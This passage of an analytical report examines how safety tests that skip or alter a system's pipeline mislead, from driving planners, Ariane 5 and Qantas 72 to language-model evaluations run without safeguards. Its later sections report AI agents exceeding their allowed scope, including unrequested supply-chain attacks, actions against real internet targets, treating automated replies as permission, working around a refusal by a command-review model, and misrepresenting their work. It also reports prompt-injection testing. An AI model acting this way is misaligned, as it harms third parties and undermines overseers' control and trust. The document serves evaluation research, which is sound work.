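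A validated error model can also become outdated. *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a detector's errors are specific to its design and trained weights. If a developer retrains the detector, the old error model describes the previous version. A test with true positions doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't use the detector.

Hanselmann and colleagues built a more detailed error model that can reproduce phantom objects, duplicate detections and errors that affect a whole group of parked cars at once. They measured a planner's collision rate on recorded scenes using three real detectors and a model of each. The rates were 3.40%, 3.20% and 3.40% with the detectors, and 3.56%, 3.36% and 3.58% with their respective models. These rates agree closely, but they don't show whether the planner failed in the same scenes, which Wong and colleagues' overlap measures.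 The comparison also used the model's most typical errors instead of a random sample, so it provides little evidence about rare errors.

### High scores and a collision

Another argument for skipping the perception software is that it can be tested separately. If the detector scores well and the planner drives safely when given true object positions, the two together might seem safe.

In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) show that testing a driving planner on perfect object positions may not be a valid way to judge it. They looked for perception errors that hardly affect a detector's score but still make the car break a driving rule, and tested two planners in five CARLA scenarios, such as overtaking and turning left across traffic. Their search first deletes one vehicle from the planner's object list for the whole run. If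 the car collides, the search shortens the deletion as much as it can without preventing the collision. It then restores more of the missing detections, with small errors in position and angle, and keeps each change that raises the detector's score and still leads to the collision.

In the left turn, one missed detection out of 390, together with position errors averaging 6 centimetres, caused a collision. This set of errors scored 0.98 on a standard scale from 0 to 1 that combines how many objects a detector finds with how accurately it places them. Most of the sets of errors the search found scored higher than 99% of a leading detector's results on real recordings.

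Standard scores miss such cases because they treat all objects and all moments alike. Piazzoni and colleagues note that a detected box can overlap the real vehicle equally well whether it is too near or too far away. If the box is a metre too far away, the planner will brake late, while the opposite error only makes it cautious. The effect of an error also depends on the planner, so no score for the detector alone can show whether the error is dangerous.

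Random tests with an error model can miss these cases too. Before the search, Sadeghi and colleagues had tuned their system until it had no collisions in 100 random draws from an error model in each scenario. At the 95% confidence level, that result is still consistent with a collision rate of up to about 3%. Hanselmann and colleagues also searched for harmful errors that were plausible under their model, and raised one planner's collision rate from 3.36% to 6.20%. The errors they found were no larger overall than the real detector's.

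These are worst cases, and neither paper shows how often they would occur on a road. When Sadeghi and colleagues changed the harmful errors slightly at random, many collisions disappeared, although the detector's score stayed high. Each failure therefore depends on a fairly exact combination of errors. But there may be very many such combinations, and nobody can add up their probabilities. Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that they can't show whether the total risk exceeds a given safety limit.

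### Simulators rebuilt from recorded drives

Recorded data avoids both the artificial images and the error model, as long as the planner stays close to what the original driver did. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares scores from recordings with scores from closed-loop simulation. For seven driving systems, the average distance between the planned and recorded paths had no correlation with how well the system drove in simulation. NAVSIM's combined score, which includes safety, had a strong positive correlation across eight systems, but the two rankings put some of them in a different order. The disagreements came mainly from the trade-off between safety and progress, and the part of the score that best predicted success in simulation was how far the car got. With so few systems, the evidence doesn't support relying on the score to choose between two similar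 ones. Both sets of scores also come from benchmarks, so the comparison can't show how either relates to driving on a road.

Newer simulators are designed to make recordings respond to the car's actions. *Pure Vision Language Action (VLA) Models* (2025) describes UniSim, which uses neural networks to reconstruct the background and the moving objects separately from a single recorded drive. UniSim can then add, remove or move vehicles and generate the camera and lidar data the car would have received from a different position. The test still runs the real perception software, and the scenes look much more like a real street than a hand-built virtual town does.

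The images are most reliable near the recorded path, because the original sensors recorded the scene only from there. *FlashDrive* (2026), which presents a faster version of a driving model, tested both versions on 100 recorded scenes in AlpaSim, an open-source simulator. The cars' greatest distance from the recorded path averaged 20.0 metres for the original and 22.4 metres for the faster version. At that distance, the simulator has to fill in much of the camera view without recorded data. Any image processing in the recording car also affects the reconstruction, so a new camera or compression setting would create a pipeline mismatch even if the simulated street looked perfect.

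*FlashDrive* reports that the collision rate fell from 0.19 to 0.15 and the rate of leaving the road from 0.41 to 0.32, and concludes that the faster version doesn't compromise safety. If each scene counts once, that is 15 collisions instead of 19, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The high rates could also mean either that the model drives badly or that the reconstructed images cause its errors. Comparing the two versions can't show which, because both ran in the same simulator.

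Realistic images don't guarantee a valid safety score. *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) tested a driving model in NeuroNCAP, which reconstructs real scenes and stages dangerous encounters in them. The researchers accidentally produced a faulty version that steered away from the road. It got an exceptionally high safety score because it never reached the staged hazards.

To check such a simulator directly against the physical car, the developer would record a set of hazards on a test track, rebuild them in the simulator, and have the same software drive through both versions. Counting the scenes where both the simulated and the physical car fail, and those where only one does, would give the measures that Wong and colleagues used, with real driving as the reference.

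## Can preprocessing itself cause a failure or give false assurance?

A driving test that skips the perception software misses the errors that software would introduce. Two accident investigations show that preprocessing stages meant to correct or remove errors can also make a system less safe. Neither case involved a learned policy, because engineers had written all the control rules by hand, so the lesson is about how to design tests.

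We can test a preprocessing stage alone by giving it raw inputs and checking its output, or a policy alone by giving it clean inputs and checking its actions. We can also test how they interact by sending raw inputs through the stage to the policy and checking what the whole system does.

### A rocket tested without its inertial units

On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 swerved, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the accident to the inertial reference system, which calculated the rocket's angles and speeds from gyroscope and accelerometer readings. The main computer used those figures to steer, so the inertial system was a preprocessing stage for the steering software.

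The software in Ariane 5's inertial reference system came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One part aligned the sensors before launch and had no use after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On Ariane 4, this had allowed a quick restart if the countdown stopped at the last moment. The alignment software converted a number related to horizontal speed from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which can't hold values above 32,767. Engineers had found seven variables that might overflow in such conversions and protected four of them. They left this one unprotected because they believed it would stay well within the limit, as it did on Ariane 4.

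Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast, and the number overflowed. The inertial unit then shut down its processor, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit had identical software and had failed the same way less than a tenth of a second earlier. The main computer interpreted the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the nozzles to their limit to correct a deviation that hadn't happened.

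Before the launch, engineers had run many closed-loop simulations of the complete flight. They used much of the real equipment, but specially written software modules took the place of both inertial units. The project had originally planned to include the real units and feed them simulated sensor signals. In 1992 it dropped that plan for four reasons:

- The units should count as fully qualified by their own equipment tests.
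- The electronics that created the test signals weren't precise enough for testing the navigation software.
- Engineers could simulate the unit's failure modes only with a model of it.
- The unit worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulation in steps of 6, which complicated the connection and could reduce precision further.

The Inquiry Board accepted that these arguments were technically valid, but saw "a definite risk" in assuming that the inertial unit's own qualification, or its use on Ariane 4, had validated it for the new rocket. It would have preferred a less accurate simulation with the real units, because engineers could check guidance precision by analysis. The substitute modules supplied the inertial system's simulated output without simulating the system in detail. A module that only outputs correct angles has no 16-bit conversion to overflow, so repeating the simulated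 flight could not have revealed the problem.

The first of the four reasons would have been good if the equipment tests had covered the new rocket's flight. The tests were rigorous about environmental conditions, but none used Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory, because the unit's specification didn't include that trajectory. The board described a test of the unit alone that would have exposed the fault. Engineers could have fed it simulated accelerometer signals that matched the predicted flight while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotation. The board says only that including the inertial system in the closed-loop simulations "could" have revealed the failure. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the whole chain of events.

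According to the board, engineers may replace a component with a simulator in a system test only after checking carefully that earlier tests covered everything the system test would now miss. The board also recommended closed-loop tests with as much real equipment as technically feasible. Furniss reported in the trade press that John Creland, the project manager for the four science satellites on board, said management had refused to approve a system test when it decided to use the Ariane 4 equipment.

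### A filter that let one pattern through

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011) explains how a filter against false sensor readings contributed to an accident on Qantas flight 72. On 7 October 2008, the Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet when it suddenly pitched nose down. It did so again, less severely, nearly three minutes later. The first movement threw almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt to the ceiling, and at least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured.

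The readings gave the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. If this angle gets too high, the wings lose lift, so the flight computers push the nose down. The aircraft had one angle-of-attack sensor on its left side and two on its right, and each sent its readings through a separate unit. On this flight, the first unit began sending brief, wildly wrong values (spikes) labelled as valid.

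The flight computers filtered the readings as follows:

1. Normally they used the average of readings 1 and 2, and limited how fast the result could change.
2. If either of those readings was too far from the middle one of the three, they held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. If any reading stayed too far from the middle one for more than 1 second, they rejected the unit that sent it for the rest of the flight.
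4. At the end of the 1.2 seconds, they used the current average of readings 1 and 2 once, without comparing the readings or limiting the change. They then returned to normal operation.

A single short spike was gone before the 1.2 seconds were up, and a lasting fault led to rejection. But if a second short spike was present just as the hold ended, the computers treated it as real. Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down in a simulation with these values:

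| Time since the first spike began | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Value used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | About 2.3° | About 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 to 1.2 seconds | Spike, then others possible | About 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| 1.2 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° |
| After about 1.6 seconds | Back to normal | About 2.3° | Falling gradually from 26° |

The limit on the rate of change, which normally blocks sudden jumps, now slowed the return to the true value. The computers moved the elevators (the control surfaces on the tail) 10 degrees in the nose-down direction, and the captain's control inputs had no effect for about 1.8 seconds. Another flight computer then took over the elevators, but it used the same filter and commanded the second pitch-down.

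For most other measurements, the computers used the middle of the three readings. That method would have kept the angle of attack near 2.3 degrees. Airbus had avoided it for angle of attack because the two sensors on the right could be wrong together, for example when the aircraft was slipping sideways. The middle reading would then be wrong even though the left sensor was correct.

### Why testing missed it

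Airbus introduced the 1.2-second hold when it redesigned the filter after a test flight in December 1991. The flight had shown that an earlier version could reject the correct left-hand unit when both right-hand readings were temporarily wrong. Airbus checked the new version with a safety assessment, simulations and tests, which included the situation that had prompted the change. Nothing in the ATSB's account suggests that these tests skipped the filter, but they did not include the pattern of inputs that the filter later failed to handle.

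The safety assessment identified the danger, a pitch-down command that the crew couldn't counteract. But the only cause it identified was two units giving wrong readings at the same time, with a calculated probability of less than one in a billion per flight hour. Airbus had considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the filter could handle them. It knew that spikes occurred but had seen very few on any one flight, and the failure analysis from the unit's manufacturer didn't include repeated spikes. According to the ATSB, the test programme would not realistically have included two spikes 1.2 seconds apart unless someone had already identified the problem.

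Ordinary operation was also unlikely to reveal the flaw. The A330 and A340 fleet flew more than 28 million hours with this filter, and Qantas 72 is the only known case in which it caused a pitch-down. In 2006, the same unit on the same aircraft had produced spurious stall warnings for half an hour, with no reported effect on the flight path.

The ATSB thinks that engineers could probably have found the flaw by systematically examining how the filter responds to every type of input in each mode, and especially as it switches between modes. It acknowledges that this would be hard to do for a whole flight control system, but considers it easier to justify for a change to one small part.

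A short search could have found this filter's flaw. Suppose a tester injects two half-second spikes and starts the second a tenth of a second later in each run, up to 3 seconds after the first starts. That takes at most 30 runs, and five of them would expose the flaw because the second spike is present when the hold ends. Starting the second spike at a random moment within a minute of the first would expose it in fewer than one run in 100. The tester needs to think of varying the time between two spikes, but doesn't need to suspect the number 1.2.

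### The same error can be harmless or dangerous

Testing the control software alone could not have revealed this fault, because pushing the nose down is the correct response to a true angle of 26 degrees. Testing the filter alone could have revealed the false value of 26 degrees, and an engineer who saw it would probably have corrected the filter. But that test would not have shown how much harm the error could do.

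As with detector errors and driving planners, the harm depended on how the control software used the false value. Of the 10 degrees of elevator movement, 6 came from a rule that applied only at high speed with the landing gear and flaps retracted. The other 4 came from a rule that waited 2 seconds before acting below 500 feet, so spikes this short could not have triggered it there. The same error would therefore not have caused this elevator movement near the ground, where a sudden dive would be most dangerous.

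A larger error could have done less harm, because a false value above 30 degrees would have made the computers switch to a simpler set of control rules without the 4-degree response.

Engineers can work out which filter errors matter in hand-written control software by looking up its thresholds, such as 500 feet or 30 degrees. A learned policy has no such list of rules, so unless a proof covers the filter's errors, the tester has to run the filter and the policy together to see how the policy responds.

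### Defences that looked stronger than they were

Testing a model together with its preprocessing can still give false assurance if the test inputs are unsuitable. An example comes from image classifiers in the late 2010s, when some researchers proposed preprocessing pictures to remove small, deliberate changes that can make a classifier give the wrong answer.

Early results with compression were encouraging. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016), a network classified 58% of unaltered pictures correctly, but only 23% after slight deliberate changes. JPEG compression raised accuracy on the altered pictures to 48%. It helped much less against the largest changes, raising accuracy only from 9% to 17%.

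Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested several kinds of preprocessing, including one that rebuilds each picture from small patches of unaltered pictures. They retrained a network on rebuilt pictures, and it correctly classified about 70% of unaltered pictures and 64 to 66% of pictures altered to fool the original network. The preprocessing therefore seemed to offer almost complete protection, but the retrained network correctly classified only 31 to 40% of pictures altered by about the same amount to fool it.

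Even the lower figures may be too favourable, because the altered pictures in the second test took account of the retrained network but not of the rebuilding step. Guo and colleagues left to future work any tests designed specifically to defeat their preprocessing. They did find that JPEG compression was a weak defence once the pictures targeted a network trained on compressed images.

All these tests included the defensive stage, but they overstated its protection because their inputs took little or no account of it. Skipping a protective stage can cause the opposite error, making a system look less safe than it is. If a real adversary can adapt to a defence, a tester has to adapt to it too, including when the defence is a filter that screens a language model's inputs.

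Later work found that the problem was common. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference, not all based on preprocessing, and found that seven relied on an effect that made standard test results look too favourable. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, concluded that the kinds of preprocessing Guo and colleagues had proposed could not withstand attacks adapted to them.

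*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes later preprocessing defences, including learned compression methods and random combinations of several kinds of preprocessing, which are meant to make it harder for attackers to adapt. To check whether a defence worked, many researchers looked for five known warning signs of misleading results and took their absence as proof that it did. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that this check isn't conclusive, because the five signs don't cover every case.

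## What does a test of the bare language model say about the product?

Safety testers often send prompts to a language model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their programs call the model thousands of times. This skips most of the software that surrounds the model in a product such as a chat app or a coding assistant. Some testers also get the developer to switch off the remaining filters.

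### One question, two inputs

Suppose someone photographs a box of painkillers and asks a health assistant, "Can I take two of these with my usual tablets?" In an earlier conversation, the same person mentioned taking a blood thinner. A tester sends the same question through an API with a photo of the same box. Here is an invented example of what the model might receive in each case:

| Stage | Tester's request | Deployed product |
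|---|---|---|
| System prompt | None | Give general information and recommend a pharmacist |
| Memory | None | A saved note that the user takes a blood thinner |
| Earlier messages | None | A short summary of the last 40 |
| Retrieval | None | Two passages from a medicines website |
| Photo | Close-up of the label | A whole kitchen table, shrunk to fit a size limit |
| Tools | None | Descriptions of a web search and a shopping tool |
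| Routing | The large model that the tester named | A smaller model, chosen because the question is short |
| Screening | The API's own filter, if it has one | Filters on both the question and the answer |

Some common painkillers raise the risk of bleeding in people who take blood thinners. The tested model's input doesn't mention the blood thinner, so a tester might mark its answer unsafe although the deployed model would have given the right warning. Conversely, the product may give a dangerous answer to a question that the tested model answered well, if shrinking the photo makes the dose on the label unreadable or the question is routed to a smaller model that is less accurate about medicines.

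Retrieval also exposes an agent to prompt injection, a risk that a test of the bare model can't reveal. An attacker plants instructions in a web page or an email, and an agent that reads them may follow them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's September 2026 flagship model, includes a test by the security firm Gray Swan with 1,810 such attacks. Gray Swan estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a given scenario at 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes the tested version of Astra as "safeguards-enabled" but doesn't describe Sol that way, so some of the improvement may come from the safeguards.

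### The same model from different providers

When a tester calls a model through an API, the provider's servers still apply a chat template and may resize images, limit the length of the conversation or run filters, so the model is not entirely bare. A tester who downloads an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the trained network) has to supply all of this.

The chat template, which marks who wrote each part of the text, is easy to get wrong. Training usually teaches a model to give the developer's text priority over the user's. If a tester's software omits the template's markers, an instruction such as "never reveal a customer's address" reaches the model as unlabeled text, and the model may give it no more weight than a user's request for the address. The tester would then blame the model for an error in the test setup. Comparing the tokens that the test and production pipelines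 produce from the same conversation would reveal the error.

Customers who rent the same open-weight model from different hosting companies may get different services. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that two providers with equally long lists of models can offer different variants, communication protocols and context windows (how much text a model can take in at once). A safety result for long conversations with one provider might therefore not hold for another that truncates them sooner.

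Providers also store the network's weights at different levels of precision, because numbers with fewer bits need less memory. *Forty Questions* (2026) tried to identify the model behind each service from its one-word answers. The answers from at least seven services selling OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b matched that model best. Three of these services ran it with 4-bit numbers, one used 8-bit numbers, and three didn't state the precision. Four of five services selling Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 matched that model best, but the fifth matched the older Kimi K2 better.

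The gpt-oss results suggest that lower precision leaves a model recognizable, but they don't show that it leaves safety unchanged. A model could give the same one-word answers and still refuse fewer dangerous requests. The odd Kimi service may have been running the wrong model, or the method may have confused two closely related ones. In either case, a safety report that names only the model doesn't fully identify the system the testers used.

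Developers can also misconfigure tests of their own models. On 22 September, less than three weeks after publishing the system card, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, because it had run the evaluation with the wrong configuration.

### What a confirmation rule changed

The system card also contains a rare controlled comparison of models with and without one of the product's instructions. OpenAI gives its deployed agents a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and ask the user, for instance before a purchase. The company tested four models in simulated workplaces with email, web browsing and sales software. It made the tasks tricky, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. The table gives the percentage of misaligned outcomes, such as payments the user hadn't authorised or leaks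 of private data.

| Model | All types, no policy | All types, with policy | Unauthorised transactions, no policy | Unauthorised transactions, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7 | 7.2 | 33.5 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5 | 5.7 | 24.6 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8 | 8.0 | 38.0 | 7.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 4.3 |

A tester who left out the policy would have found more than twice as many bad outcomes for Sol as with the default instructions, but almost the same number for Astra. So no fixed correction can convert a score without the policy into a score with it.

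Comparisons between models change too. Sol's rate is 5.5 times Astra's without the policy and 2.7 times with it. Luna does slightly worse than Sol without the policy and slightly better with it. OpenAI's table doesn't include sample sizes, so the reversal between Luna and Sol could be due to chance, but the large drops for the three older models probably aren't.

The effect also depends on the type of harm. For Sol, the policy cut unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths but unauthorised messages to outsiders by only about a third. Astra leaked data slightly more often with the policy than without it (4.5% against 4.3%), so the policy probably made no difference to its leaks.

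The figures with the policy are relevant to people who use OpenAI's own agents, which include the policy by default. A company that builds its own agent through the API without such a rule would probably learn more from the figures without the policy. Neither set measures how often these outcomes happen in ordinary work, because OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke problems.

OpenAI tested for deception without the standard developer prompt, which its products include partly to prevent deception. In coding tasks at the highest reasoning effort, Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as Astra. The confirmation test is a reason to doubt that this ratio would be the same in the product.

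### A product can have several pipelines

Even a tester who uses the finished app may test only one version of it. When OpenAI believes a user is under 18, the model applies stricter limits and the app adds its own protections. Another OpenAI safeguard, called safety context, combines warning signs from several conversations. OpenAI also makes the model refuse a broader range of requests about hacking from accounts it considers higher risk.

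A test through an ordinary adult account therefore doesn't show what a 15-year-old would receive. The test could also change the pipeline. If an evaluator sends hundreds of harmful prompts from one account, the company may classify that account as high risk and answer later prompts with a more cautious system than most customers use. Using a new account for each prompt would avoid this, but it would also prevent safety context from working as it does for a real user.

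OpenAI's system card mixes results from different pipelines. The company tested protections for teenagers with those protections switched on, but ran its general tests of harmful requests and its tests of jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model ignore its safety training) without the product's other safeguards. It says the general tests are meant to ensure that the model's own behaviour is good enough. A reader who wants to know what a user would experience has to check the conditions of each result.

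### What happens when the filters are off?

To see what evaluators can learn from a safeguards-off test, let $S$ be a situation in which the model might do harm, $A$ an attempt by the model to do it, and $M$ the event that the safeguards miss the attempt. For a single attempt, and for safeguards that can only block, the probability of harm in a randomly chosen task is

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(S) \times P(A \mid S) \times P(M \mid S, A)$$

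A safeguards-off test estimates the second factor for the situations the evaluators chose. It doesn't measure how often users create such situations or how often the filters would miss the attempt.

A test with the filters on estimates the last two factors multiplied together, so it can't distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one behind a good filter. Suppose one model attempts something harmful in 30% of such situations and its filter misses 1% of the attempts. Another model makes an attempt in only 3%, but its filter misses 10%. Both products fail in 0.3% of runs, and each has about a 22% chance of completing 500 runs without a failure. But if a software fault switched off both filters, the first product would do harm ten times as often as the second.

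The formula needs a correction for agents, which can try again after a block. If a filter has an independent 1% chance of missing each attempt, an agent that makes 20 attempts has an 18% chance of getting at least one through. A test with safeguards off can't show whether an agent would keep trying after being blocked, because nothing blocks it.

OpenAI tested this separately with Auto-review, a second model that checks risky commands in its coding product, Codex. Each run started just after Auto-review refused a command. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by issuing a similar command, and Astra never did. OpenAI built the test after it finished training Astra, so Astra couldn't have learned these tasks.

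### The 29.2% result for GPT-6 Astra

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave a pre-release version of Astra a difficult cybersecurity exercise to see whether it would attack targets outside the exercise. AISI looked in particular for unrequested supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker puts malicious code into software that other people rely on.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the institute turned off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters that should block such attacks, to measure what the model attempts "with no interventions". Other language models simulated the whole environment, including the internet, so Astra couldn't reach any real system. Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI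 simulations*). GPT-5.5 never did, but AISI gave it a smaller set of tests.

These figures support the claim that, in these simulated exercises and without its cyber classifiers, pre-release Astra completed unrequested supply-chain attacks more often than the two older models. They don't mean that 29.2% of Astra's users, or even of those who use it for security work, would see such an attack. At that rate, if one task in 10,000 created a comparable situation and the product's safeguards missed 1% of attacks, about 3 tasks in 10 million would lead to an attack that gets past them. If the safeguards missed half of the attacks, the rate would be 50 times higher. AISI's result is consistent with both scenarios, because the institute tested neither the filters nor ordinary use.

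Besides the classifiers, the test lacked a person to answer the agent's requests for permission. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated message told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automated. In a product, a user might have refused. The test was therefore realistic for an agent that works unattended, but probably too pessimistic for one whose user reads its questions.

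The wording of the task also mattered. AISI repeated the test on the ten scenarios most likely to trigger the behaviour, this time telling Astra more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope. Constantin reports that full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. OpenAI's earlier system card gives different counts for AISI's tests. Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. AISI may have changed the scenarios or how it counted attacks between the two publications, so the 12% and the 29.2% are not directly comparable. In both sets of results, though, clear instructions prevented most of the attacks, even with the filters off.

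A developer can't rely on instructions alone, though. Astra still attacked in 4 of the 49 runs with the plainer wording, and one successful supply-chain attack can affect every user of the software.

### Two tests that rank the models differently

Safeguards-off tests can rank the same models differently, so they don't measure a fixed property of a model. Sol behaved more dangerously than Astra in an OpenAI experiment that also ran without the production safeguards. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises, and planted an easier target in the surrounding equipment, where the model was not supposed to look. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none.

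Both experiments gave the models very hard problems and a tempting way to cheat, but they ranked the models in opposite orders. Perhaps Astra learned in training to leave nearby equipment alone but didn't apply that rule to software projects on the internet. OpenAI developed its test after the July incident in which its agents attacked the Hugging Face platform, and says Astra's training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in general. Alternatively, Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, which AISI names as the main limitation of its results.

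A company that runs Astra without classifiers therefore can't take OpenAI's result of zero as evidence that Astra will respect every boundary, and OpenAI warns against drawing that conclusion.

### "That isn't the version we released"

In December 2026, AISI published another result from testing models with their safeguards off. Its researchers had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted attack route, and told three OpenAI models to take control of the network's research systems. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that weren't cut short, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. If the runs were independent, 12 successes out of 12 imply that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate is at least about 78%, at the 95%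 confidence level.

This test measured what the models can do when someone asks for an attack, whereas the September test measured what Astra does without being asked. Neither result can replace the other, because a model might be capable of an attack it never attempts on its own, or might often attempt one and usually fail.

According to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model has stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests. OpenAI added that customers who want broader access have to pass an additional security review.

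Evaluators could settle the point about the version by repeating the test on the released model, again with the filters off. If the results were similar, that part of the objection would fail.

Safeguards matter a great deal when assessing whether an ordinary customer could use the product to break into a company. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that its results "do not reflect performance where safeguards are engaged". Safeguards matter less to someone defending a network, because attackers may one day have an equally capable model without filters. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre acknowledged that the tested models lacked the public version's barriers, but still told organisations to reassess their defences urgently.

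OpenAI gives some customers broader access after an extra review, so not all customers have the same protections. If fewer filters apply to a vetted security company, the product it uses is closer to what AISI tested.

The network was also missing some defences that a real company might have. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several of the gaps:

- No human or AI team was responding to the attacks.
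- One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- A mistake in the router's configuration let the models reach internal services that should have been closed to them.

All of these made the attacks easier. But AISI says that better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. So even with the same model and no filters, a real attack on a well-defended company could be less or more likely to succeed than the attacks in the test.

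### When the tested version causes the harm

An unfiltered model can do harm during testing, even if no customer has access to it. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled. Neither model was on sale in the configuration AISI tested, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*.

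AISI had given the agents live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. OpenAI says the instructions named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several they were not, but didn't explain how they could use the open internet. The programmer Simon Willison called the outcome "entirely unsurprising", given the internet access and AISI's practice of disabling classifiers. That may be too strong, since agents took such action in only 10 of the 122 runs. But a rate of about 8% is far too high for a system with access to the real internet.

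In these runs, the agents' actions reached real targets, so the test pipeline was also the production pipeline. Evaluators who remove a product's safeguards have to replace them with their own, such as isolation from the internet or a person who can stop the run. In the September test of Astra, AISI had language models simulate everything the agent could reach. This prevented real damage, but it also gave Astra more evidence that its targets were simulated.

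## Does replaying real production inputs predict failures after release?

Writers of test prompts have to guess what users will ask and what else the model will receive with the question. A developer whose product already has users can start from their conversations instead, as OpenAI has begun doing before releases. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), all at OpenAI, measured how well this works in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026.

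### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose someone asked ChatGPT to look up a train time when it was running GPT-5.2. To simulate the release of GPT-5.4, the researchers keep the conversation up to that request, delete GPT-5.2's answer and have GPT-5.4 write a new one. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from the old model's recent conversations, and keep everything up to and including each message.
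2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close to the product's as possible.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind, grade every reply, and use the share of bad replies as the forecast.
5. After release, grade the new model's real replies in the same way and compare.

Another language model, GPT-5 Thinking, did the grading, checking for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve disallowed or harmful content, such as hate speech or help with violent crime, and most of the others involve dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

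The stored conversation supplies the user's words and the earlier replies, but the researchers have to recreate the tools and the software that runs the model. So even with real inputs, the test pipeline can differ from the production pipeline.

### Usually right about the direction

Before a release, a developer mainly wants to know which kinds of misbehaviour will become more common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation's predictions with those from Challenging Prompts, a test that OpenAI already used for release decisions. The test uses real prompts that earlier models handled badly, and OpenAI warns that the test's error rates don't represent average traffic. For example, GPT-5.4 gave disallowed hateful replies to 5.7% of the relevant test prompts, but only 0.039% of its replies in production were hateful.

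The two tests could be compared on nine kinds of disallowed content across three releases, for 27 cases in total. In 13 of these, the failure rate in production changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). For example, when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, failures on Challenging Prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but such failures in production fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. The simulation had predicted a similar fall.

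Part of the gap between 92% and 54% comes from one category, extremism. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were ties in that category, where no model failed on any of the prompts, so the test gave no direction. Without extremism, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and Challenging Prompts 7 out of 10. The simulation's successes on extremism rest on a handful of conversations, because the rates were only about 1 or 2 in 100,000.

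Before a release, a developer has only the simulation's forecasts to indicate which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Based on the published figures, the simulation forecast a change that large in 12 of the 27 cases, and the rate moved in the forecast direction in 10 of those 12, which is still a useful record. Over all 27 cases, including those where little changed, the simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

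### Hard to beat "no change"

The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. The table shows eight of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, given as rates per 100,000 replies. In "calculator hacking", the model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had searched for something.

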